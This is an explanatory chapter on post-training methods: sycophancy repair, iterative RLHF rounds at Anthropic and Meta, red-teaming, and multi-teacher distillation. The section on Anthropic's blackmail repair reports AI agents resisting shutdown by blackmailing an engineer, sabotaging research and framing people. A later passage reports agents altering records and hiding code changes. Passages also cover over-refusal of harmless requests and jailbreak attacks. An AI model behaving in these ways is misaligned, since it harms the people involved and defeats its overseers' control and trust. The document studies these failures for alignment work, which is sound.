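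Measuring only how much accuracy dropped under questioning could have hidden this damage and made the repair look like a success. When the researchers asked the original model whether it was sure, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 43.5%, because it was already so low. The model trained on both kinds of pair scored 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after it.

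Newer experiments have found the same problem with methods that don't involve training data. One is *steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations as it runs. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a steering method that passed a test of unwanted agreement but also made the model agree less with correct statements. Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also backfire. *SWAY* (2026) reports that such an instruction made two Claude models more likely to disagree with the user, but made a Llama model agree more.

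### Choosing the form

Developers can turn the same case into a demonstration, a preference pair or an RL environment. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) uses demonstrations in which the user gives misleading feedback and the assistant reasons step by step, rejects it and restates the correct answer. The corrected invoice, with its working shown, would be a demonstration of this kind.

Sometimes the model can write the demonstrations itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) collected a model's answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user suggested a wrong one. If the model answers "What is 17 times 6?" with 102 and shows its working, that answer becomes the target for "I think it's 112, but what is 17 times 6?" Nobody has to write the answers, and they never come from an older, weaker model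 or follow outdated rules. But the target doesn't mention the user's mistake, so the model won't learn to explain it. The method also assumes that the plain answer is good. If it were 112, the training would reinforce that error.

Irpan and colleagues compared several forms of the same repair. They built preference pairs that ranked the answer to the plain question above the answer the model gave under pressure. DPO on these pairs worked extremely well for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but was the worst of the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Old demonstrations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than fresh ones for every model, except that the two tied on sycophancy for the smallest. No form was best in every case, so developers have to try more than one on their own model.

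The team also tried these methods on jailbreaks. Fresh demonstrations reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The researchers had left out harmless counterparts so they could compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding them would solve the problem. Old demonstrations were not consistently worse than fresh ones here. They came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much more recent model than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

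In an RL environment for the invoice, a simulated user would insist on 112, and a program would check that the final total was 102. In other episodes, the user would attach a new price list that puts the items at 7 dollars, making 119 the correct total. Mohsin and Fox (2026) argue in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that a single score doesn't distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence, so they built a reward from five parts: resisting pressure, following the supplied material, staying consistent, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. On an outside test, the trained models also became up to 17 points less likely to adopt an answer suggested in the prompt, although the training had included no pressure of that kind.

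Teams don't have to choose one form of training data at the start. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of their experiments because it let them try many versions of a dataset quickly. They report that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the rewards were suitable.

### Preserving other abilities

Training on a thousand conversations about wrong totals can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. To guard against this, A3 mixed in ordinary post-training prompts with answers the model had written before the repair, so that part of the training reinforced existing behavior. It also used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

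The best mixture depends on the model and the failure, so A3 searched for it over 30 training runs. After each run, it could change the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter, the share of ordinary data and the weight of each hypothesis. It aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few mistakes on harmless requests as possible.

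Zhang and colleagues mainly tested A3 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. On the sycophancy hypotheses that A3 had kept out of training, the repaired model failed in 5.3% of harmful cases and was too defensive in 1.1% of harmless ones. On an outside sycophancy test, where lower is better, the model's score fell from 68% to 42%. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 52.9% to 52.4%, but the margins of error of 2.5 points are too wide to confirm that the loss stayed within the 1% limit.

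The remaining 42% suggests that A3's family of cases covered only part of what other researchers mean by sycophancy, although the two sycophancy tests measure different things and their rates are not directly comparable. A3's cases still worked better than an older published dataset against sycophancy. When the team fine-tuned the same model on that dataset, using the settings that had worked best for A3, the model became more sycophantic.

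In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that produced the worst answers, rewrote those answers and fine-tuned on them. On the final test, the failure rate for jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one request was still 12.7%, above the 5% target. They think A3 did better because it used earlier results to choose new cases and adjust the mixture.

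A3 was much less successful with Llama 3.1 8B, which lost existing abilities more easily during training. To protect them, the agent used 85% of the training budget for ordinary data. At that ratio, 1,000 repair conversations would come with about 5,700 ordinary ones. The failure rate fell by only a little over 2%, and the rate of mistakes on harmless requests by a little over 6%. Without this protection, a random mixture with the settings chosen for Qwen reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%, close to guessing on a test with up to ten options per question.

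Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the repair data to the general post-training data instead of training a finished model further. This would avoid a separate stage that can overwrite earlier learning, but it means waiting for the next full training run.

### Retesting on unseen variants

After the repair, the team needs to measure both kinds of change, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded their final answers. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the share of right answers that the model abandons and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the challenge changes accuracy by

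$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of multiplication problems right. When challenged, it abandons 20% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones, so the challenge raises its accuracy by 4 points. A repair that cuts both rates to a quarter of their original values would look excellent in a test of sycophancy, because the model would abandon only 5% of its right answers. But it would also correct only 10% of its wrong ones, and the challenge would raise its accuracy by just 1 point. If the repair had left the correction rate at 40%, the challenge would have raised accuracy by 13 points.

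When Lee steered the model Qwen3-4B until it stopped abandoning right answers altogether, the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

The length of the reply also matters. When Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A retest of the multiplication repair should therefore leave the model room to redo the calculation. It should also score the final answer instead of the tone, because another model, OLMo-2 7B, began about 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, often while keeping its correct answer. Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters and one wording of the challenge, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models or other wordings.

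A fuller retest separates pressure from evidence. The benchmark in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) asks each question under six conditions:

1. no pressure and no extra information
2. a user who pushes for the right answer
3. a user who pushes for a wrong answer
4. information that agrees with the model's original answer
5. information that conflicts with it
6. a user's false claim together with conflicting information

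In the invoice version of the last condition, the user insists the total is 112, but the attached price list shows 7 dollars per item, which makes it 119. A model that has learned only to keep answering 102 gets this wrong, and so does one that accepts the user's figure.

### Anthropic's repair of blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues set out to repair a failure that involved longer chains of action than a sycophantic answer does. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from many developers in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research. Anthropic calls such behavior agentic misalignment.

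Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes: the safety training might have rewarded the behavior by accident, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They think the third was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools, while the tests put the model in charge of an email account. They suspect the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

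They also found that misbehavior fell during RL, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. But that RL run used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it is better evidence about the safety rewards than about training for abilities such as programming.

#### Answers with and without reasons

The team first trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor. The researchers sampled answers, kept about 10,000 in which the assistant behaved well (about 30 million tokens), and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misaligned actions on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting answers with the preference model that Anthropic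 used for RL worked even less well, perhaps because that model was also bad at judging such situations.

The researchers then sampled new answers with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant still declined to do wrong, but it usually explained its ethical reasons too. Training on the best set of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 conversations in every set gave similar results, so set size doesn't explain the difference. A larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

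In the multiplication example, the weaker kind of demonstration would be an invoice with the right total. The stronger kind would also explain that the customer will rely on the figure, and that agreeing to a wrong figure would not help the user. Nobody has tested whether the explanation matters as much for sycophancy as it did for blackmail.

#### Advice to a user in a dilemma

The most efficient set, the "difficult advice" data, looked quite different from the tests. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit above which defensive measures need human approval. The assistant declines to name a number, asks what went wrong in an earlier automated response, and suggests faster approval procedures.

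Claude wrote a scenario based on part of its constitution and improved the wording of the request. It answered the request after being instructed to follow the constitution, then rewrote its answer while referring to the relevant passage. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the three tests as training on the 85-million-token set. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehavior.

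The last rewriting step was essential. Without it, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, close to the original 22%. Leaving out the step that improved the request's wording raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. So changing the setting from action to advice did little until the answers were good enough. The rewriting may have improved several things at once, including the reasoning, the tone and the choice of advice, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

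A similar set for the invoice might have a bookkeeper ask what to do about a manager who wants to bill 17 items at 6 dollars each as 112 dollars. The assistant would recommend checking for shipping costs or a price change, then raising the error with the manager. If the model later refused to write the wrong invoice itself, that would be good evidence that it had learned something more general than what a correct invoice looks like.

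#### Training on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expects of AIs before it learns to be an assistant. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a base model's next-token training on model-written texts meant to resemble ordinary pretraining material. Their texts included blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The model then went through SFT on ordinary conversations. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the texts did not deal specifically with blackmail.

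Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. The team suspects that the question-and-answer format may also teach the model to invent facts on the topic, a risk known from Gekhman and colleagues' work. A model could memorize the constitution without following it, but in these experiments models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less.

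The improvement has to last through the RL that follows. To check this, the team prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them with document training, and ran RL on all four. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned afterward. RL also worked slightly better when the environments included varied instructions and descriptions of tools, even though the model never needed the tools.

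Other researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens), trained a second on a matching set about badly behaved AIs, and gave a third neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning.

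On questions close to the documents, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the earlier study. On realistic chat tests, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs mostly did about equally well, though in one test the latter behaved better. On tests of agents, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of AI may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behavior faster during RL.

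The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Anthropic used documents about a detailed constitution and then ran RL that also taught harmlessness. OpenAI used fictional scenarios, and its later training contained no safety data. The effect may last only when later training supports it. OpenAI also notes that it tried one kind of document, may have used too few, and did not check whether the training made models better at recognizing when they were being tested.

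### When a narrow repair is enough

Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on the failing cases when the problem is narrow, such as a specific jailbreak. But they regard blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure, and warn that training on cases like the test can stop the blackmail without fixing that failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. The training also made the blackmail test less useful for finding the remaining problems.

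Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on cases similar to the test, so its score is weak evidence about its behavior elsewhere. Later models were not trained on such cases, so their scores are more informative, though Anthropic changed many other parts of its training at the same time.

The researchers list several limits to their results. Their tests cover a finite set of situations and can't rule out harmful behavior in others. They ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they can't fully explain why the methods work. Other companies with different models and training systems may get different results. The researchers also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in RL environments that reward cheating. Developers would have to correct the rewards in those environments.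 A follow-up Anthropic study searched more broadly in simulated workplaces and found other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

The right repair for the invoice failure depends on how far the failure extends. If the model copies false totals into invoices but resists false dates, doses and deadlines, a few hundred demonstrations with harmless counterparts may be enough. If it accepts false information in all of these cases, training on invoices addresses only one symptom of a broader problem. To find out, the team can test the model on a distant family of cases, such as medical doses, before and after the invoice repair, without ever training on that family. If only the invoices improve, the broader problem probably remains.

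*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that shows how a narrow repair can go slightly too far. Skye and Eam started with a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that somebody had modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They gave another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, 12 hours to restore safe behavior by writing demonstrations and fine-tuning Gemma on them. GPT-6.1 Sol could test its attempts repeatedly on 338 development questions. Another 337 questions were held back until it had chosen its final version, which had trained on 1,098 different conversations. A model graded every answer three times.

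| Held-out result | Google's release | Refusals removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than Google's own release but refused harmless requests about three times as often. Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points on the increase in such refusals, which the chosen version met on the development questions but exceeded on the held-out ones. The 348 judgments cover only 116 harmless questions, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 12%. Both sets of questions came from the same two benchmarks, XSTest and StrongREJECT, and the researchers recommend that future tests use kinds of scenario that the repairing agent has never seen.

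## How the stages repeat in rounds

Skye and Eam didn't learn that their repaired model refused too many harmless requests until they ran the held-out questions after training. A team with more time would add harmless requests to the data and train again. A round is one pass of data collection, training and testing, and its results guide the next round. Developers need several rounds even if they make no mistakes, because each round changes the model, and data collected for the old model suits the new one less well.

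### Why data and attacks go stale

A reward model learns from answers that earlier checkpoints wrote. Suppose most comparisons in the first round set an invoice with the right total against one with a wrong total. The reward model learns to score right totals highly. By the fourth round, the language model almost always gets the total right, and people now prefer the invoice that explains the correction briefly. The reward model has seen few such pairs and might score the two invoices in one pair 2.1 and 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means a 52% chance that a judge prefers the first. RL will still push the language model toward whatever produced the extra 0.1, even though that difference may just be an error in the reward model.

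Old comparisons also lose their value for direct methods such as DPO, because the model's remaining faults are in answers that nobody has compared yet. If the model now confirms the wrong total of 112 once in a million attempts, training with DPO on a pair where that answer is rejected can make the error even rarer, but users will notice no difference.

Developers often add the attack prompts that worked in one round, or close variants of them, to the next round's training data, so the new model resists them. A red team that only reuses its old attacks will therefore report steady improvement, whether or not the model resists new ones.

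### What changes and what stays fixed

Developers have to renew most of the training data in each round, but they can tell whether a round helped only if they measure the old and new checkpoints the same way.

| Renewed each round | Kept the same when comparing checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Prompts, with harder ones as the model improves | Held-out test items and their answer key |
| Sampled answers and preference pairs | The judge and the scoring rule |
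| The reward model used in training | The reward model used to score both checkpoints |
| Red-team attacks | The definition of a failure, and the testers' skill, time and access |
| Demonstrations chosen from the newest answers | The limit on answer length and the sampling settings |

The reward model appears in both columns because its scores have no fixed zero. If the third round's reward model gives the third checkpoint an average of 2.0 and the fourth round's gives the fourth checkpoint 2.4, those averages don't show which checkpoint is better. The same reward model has to score both for the comparison to mean anything. Even then, a checkpoint trained against that reward model has an unfair advantage, so people or an independent judge should confirm the result.

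Developers also decide whether each round continues from the last checkpoint or starts again from the pretrained model. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 projects described below, Meta went back to the pretrained model each time. Improvements from earlier rounds carried over only through the training data, so dropping a bad batch from that data could remove its influence completely.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

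The best-documented examples of repeated rounds are older ones, from 2022 to 2024. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic project that preceded the company's work on Constitutional AI. The team used models with 52 billion parameters and did no SFT on human demonstrations. It started with context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt the way it would answer with one. The prompt in this case contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. All further training was RL on preferences.

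Crowdworkers compared answers from three generations of models:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers, usually 16, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RL models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In the last phase, Bai and colleagues trained the best RL model they could, collected comparisons of its answers, and mixed them with the older comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new RL model. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs in the first group of comparisons, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. It had trained on all three groups, so unfamiliar answers can't fully explain the decline. They conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. Adding new comparisons can make a reward model more accurate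 on unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of ranking two good answers that are similar.

To see when a reward model stops being reliable, the team split its older comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then ran RL against one and used the other as a check. Their scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. This test probably detects the problem late, because two reward models trained on similar data can share errors.

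Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first group of data and another on the same number, with about 15,000 from each of the three groups. Workers preferred the model trained on the mixture, so the gain came from the kind of data, not the amount. The experiment doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed, because a third of the mixture came from the second group. The pool of workers also changed during the project, and the team thinks its quality probably improved.

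RL makes a model's answers less varied, which would have narrowed the data a little more each week. The team reduced this risk by deploying several checkpoints at once, from different weeks and different points in training.

The safety data caused more trouble. In red-team conversations, workers marked the more harmful of two answers and continued from it to explore how badly the model might behave. The data contained many examples of what to avoid, but few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Early models became over-trained on harmlessness and told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. The team partly solved this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RL. The weekly rounds updated only the helpfulness data, because the team collected no new red-team comparisons during them.

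### Llama 2

Meta used the same idea on a larger scale for its open chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. When researchers compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, the model's were often as good, so they moved their budget to collecting preference comparisons. They collected 1,418,091 of these in weekly batches.

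Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it scores answers from a newer model, so it gathered comparisons with its latest models before each new tuning run. It trained two reward models, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both helpful and unsafe. On Meta's helpfulness test pairs, the helpfulness model ranked 63.2% correctly and the safety model only 56.2%. During RL, Meta used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as risky or if the score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the prompt tags were very important.

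#### Choosing the best of several answers

Meta trained five successive versions with human feedback, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used rejection sampling, which meant generating several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one the reward model scored highest. After V4, it followed rejection sampling with RL using PPO. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and Meta trained the smaller models on those answers.

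If the scores of a model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0 above it, and the best of 100 is 2.5. The benefit per extra sample shrinks quickly. It also depends on how much the answers vary, since extra samples don't help if they are all identical. Developers control this variety with the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. Tuning changed the best temperature, so Meta had to readjust it between rounds. For one of the RLHF models, the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 when the model wrote 10 to 100 answers.

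*Llama 2* calls the selected answer the "new gold standard" for its prompt, but an outdated reward model may have selected that answer only because it gave it too high a score.

#### A regression in rhyming

V3 trained only on selected answers from V2. It was better overall, but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. A reward model that gives little weight to rhyme could cause this, since each round would select somewhat worse rhymes and the next model would imitate them. Meta trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier rounds. The company says this solved the problem but gives no figures.

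Early versions also stopped following instructions such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. After V3, Meta made training conversations by attaching the instruction to every user message and sampling the latest model's replies. It then removed the instruction from all but the first message and trained the model on the result. After this training, the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

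#### Old attacks and new ones

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, red teamed Meta's models over several months. Meta used their conversations in fine-tuning and in training the reward models, then had the testers attack the next model. Over several iterations, successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

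Meta also replayed prompts that had caused failures in earlier red-teaming exercises, and each new model resisted 90% of them on average. The number of new failures testers found per hour fell much more slowly than this would suggest, by 75% over several iterations combined. Even the hourly rate is only a rough guide to progress, because testers gain experience and try different attacks.

To save money, Meta chose between candidates within a round using scores from the latest reward models, and had people evaluate only the major versions. As a check, it also used a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence between its scores and those of the main reward models. In the next batch of comparisons, Meta had the new and previous models each write one of the two answers, so annotators compared the two versions on new prompts at no extra cost.

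### Llama 3

A year later Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same sequence each time:

1. Annotators compared answers from two different models and sometimes edited the better one, which produced a third answer that ranked above both.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best available checkpoint wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose one. For some skills, Meta used the checkpoint that was best at that skill.
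4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the chosen answers, synthetic data and a little human-curated data.
5. It then applied DPO, mainly with the newest comparisons.
6. At each stage, it averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings.

The second and fifth steps treat old comparisons differently. The reward model has to judge both bad and good answers, so old pairs are still useful to it. DPO changes the language model directly, so recent pairs suit it better because they contain the kinds of answer the model now writes. Meta discarded pairs whose answers were nearly equal, which makes sense given the results for Llama 2. Its safety reward model was right on 94.3% of the safety pairs that annotators called clearly different, but on only 55.3% of those where they saw hardly any difference.

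Meta also added a fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, to keep the probability of the preferred answer from falling along with that of the rejected one.

As Meta's model improved, annotators wrote more complex prompts aimed at its weaknesses. But when a model generates its own training data, the next round trains it on its own habits. Data from the early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or balance them.

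Meta's work on programming showed that training data a model writes for itself needs an outside check. The smaller Llama models improved when they trained on programs from a larger one, but the largest model gained nothing from its own programs and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the programs, gave the model the error messages and let it correct its code. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta collected about a million dialogues this way, and each round's model wrote better ones for the next round.

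Stricter checking could also lower performance. For other programming answers, earlier Llama models gave one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only answers with both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter removed most of the answers to the hardest prompts. Meta revised the answers to those prompts until they passed, and performance recovered. Guha and colleagues may have avoided a similar failure by keeping unverified solutions to hard problems.

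### Specialists that teach one student

By 2026 several developers had replaced much of this sequence. Lambert and Timbers explain that RL on mathematics, programming and tool use in a single run eventually improves one skill at the expense of another. Separate teams can train specialist models at the same time, but the developer then has to combine them. One way to do this is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the general model (the student) generates an answer to a prompt and the specialist in that subject (the teacher) scores each token.

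In the simplest version, the training signal for a token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. Suppose the student has written "7 times 6 is" and gives "42" a probability of 0.6 and "52" a probability of 0.4. The teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. If the student writes "52", the signal is −3.0, and if it writes "42", the signal is +0.5. Where the two models agree, the signal is zero.

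On average, this training reduces the reverse KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.98} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.02} \approx 0.90$$

A student trained with this method only has to avoid text the teacher assigns a low probability, whereas a student fine-tuned on the teacher's text has to cover everything the teacher might write. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialist teachers, compares the method to imitation learning in which the expert also corrects the learner. If the student still writes "52", the teacher rates the next words in light of that mistake, which a fixed demonstration can't do. The method also takes little compute, because each prompt goes to one teacher, which only has to read the student's answer.

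The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the method for language models in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi began with SFT, trained about six specialists with rewards suited to each subject, and then trained the student on the specialists' ratings. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on the method, reports that the student matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. This is good evidence that specialists can be combined with little loss, but it doesn't show that the result is better than ordinary RL in stages with the same data and computation.

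In a smaller experiment, *MOPD* used a much larger and stronger model as the mathematics teacher, instead of one that shared the student's origin, and training became unstable. In one version that compared only the most probable tokens, scores on two benchmarks fell from 51.8 and 64.8 to below 1. A teacher, like a reward model, may give poor guidance on text unlike its own.

Developers have varied the basic method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for subjects such as mathematics, programming, tool use and following instructions, each trained with SFT and then GRPO. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, not only for the token the student chose. This takes much more engineering but loses less information when there are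 many teachers. Xiaomi's later model, MiMo-V2.5, adds a reward for the final result so the student can become better than its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that one of MiMo-V2.5's teachers is a frozen copy of the student itself. It anchors the student on prompts where the other teachers would pull it toward unfamiliar text.

Some of these recipes still use rounds. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA prepared the student with SFT, RL with verifiable rewards and a warm-up stage. It then ran two iterations of distillation with more than ten teachers, and Lambert and Timbers report that it refreshed the teachers between iterations. The student's answers are always new, but a teacher trained for an earlier version of the student may have less left to teach it.

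Even a single training step can make data slightly out of date. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a distillation stage in which NVIDIA trained the larger model, Super, on its own answers from one step earlier. NVIDIA weighted each token by how much its probability had changed since then, and ignored tokens with weights below 0.2 or above 5. The smaller model, Lightning, had no such stage.

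### RL in stages

Other recent models stay closer to the older sequence. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a Chinese model that went through SFT, RL for reasoning, RL for tasks with tools, and a general RL stage for human-style alignment. Each stage could damage what an earlier one had taught, so the developers finished by distilling skills from the earlier stages back into the model, using its own answers. The two approaches overlap, because developers who train separate specialists also use distillation to combine them.

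MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model that Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained without distillation from other companies' models. The developers ran three long RL "climbs" to train different specialists, fine-tuned one model on the specialists' written solutions, and then ran a final RL climb on that model. Unlike the students of MiMo and DeepSeek, the combined model first learned from solutions it hadn't written, then practiced on its own in the final climb. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the post-training data included more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and more than 160,000 programming questions.

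The table summarizes the order of training in each recipe.

| Model | Order of training |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT; about six specialists; distillation into one student |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and RL for each of more than ten specialists; distillation into one student |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT; RL with verifiable rewards; two iterations of distillation from more than ten teachers |
| GLM-5 | SFT; RL for reasoning; RL for tool use; general RL; distillation from earlier stages |
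| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three specialist RL runs; SFT on their solutions; final RL run |

No experiment compares these recipes on the same base model and data, so the models' benchmark scores can't settle which order is best.

### People, preferences and safety data in the 2026 recipes

Every recipe in the table still uses demonstrations, but people may have written few of them. Microsoft's page *MAI Thinking 1* says that the model's SFT stage used answers generated by models. *DeepSeek-V4* calls its demonstrations "high-quality, domain-specific data", which people or models could have written.

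Developers now use preferences at different points in the process. DeepSeek trained its specialists with reward models built for each subject's success criteria, and GLM-5's general RL stage was for human-style alignment. NVIDIA gave an "alignment teacher" 30% of the distillation for Nemotron 3.5 Super, more than any other teacher. Three teachers for images and video had 20% each, and a copy of the student had the remaining 10%. Preferences can also serve as a form of evaluation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes human preference data as a direct signal of whether better benchmark scores mean a better experience for users.

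Safety data and red teaming are harder to locate. Lambert and Timbers's survey gives the order of training for all these models but mentions neither. A developer could include safe answers in the demonstrations, train one specialist on attacks, or reward safe behavior during general RL, and a short list of stages might look the same in all three cases. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but that doesn't show the developers of these five models do the same.

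### A worked round

The following example, which uses invented numbers, describes the fourth round of a project to train an assistant that writes invoices and checks calculations. The training stages follow the same order as Llama 3's.

1. **Compare.** The current and previous checkpoints each answer 5,000 new prompts. Annotators compare the answers, and the team discards 1,000 near-ties. Of the other 4,000 pairs, it keeps 3,600 for training and 400 for testing the reward model.
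2. **Update the reward model.** The old reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly in its own round, but ranks only 64% of the new ones correctly. The team trains a new one on 40,000 older pairs and the 3,600 new ones, and it reaches 69%.
3. **Select answers.** The current checkpoint writes 12 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, 240,000 in all. The new reward model picks the best answer to each prompt. The team drops every prompt whose best answer scores below a set threshold, which leaves 16,400 demonstrations.
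4. **Attack.** Red teamers spend 40 hours on the current checkpoint and find 60 failures, or 1.5 per hour. The team sorts them into six families and writes 100 harmful cases and 100 harmless counterparts for each. Four families supply 800 demonstrations, and the team reserves the other two for testing.
5. **Train.** The team fine-tunes the base model on the 17,200 demonstrations and applies DPO with the 3,600 new pairs.
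6. **Test.** Both checkpoints take the same tests with the same settings, and the red teamers spend another 40 hours on the new one.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false figure (500 fixed cases) | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Fails on the reserved attack families (200 cases) | 31% | 14% |
| Wrongly contradicts a user who is right (200 cases) | 4.0% | 4.5% |
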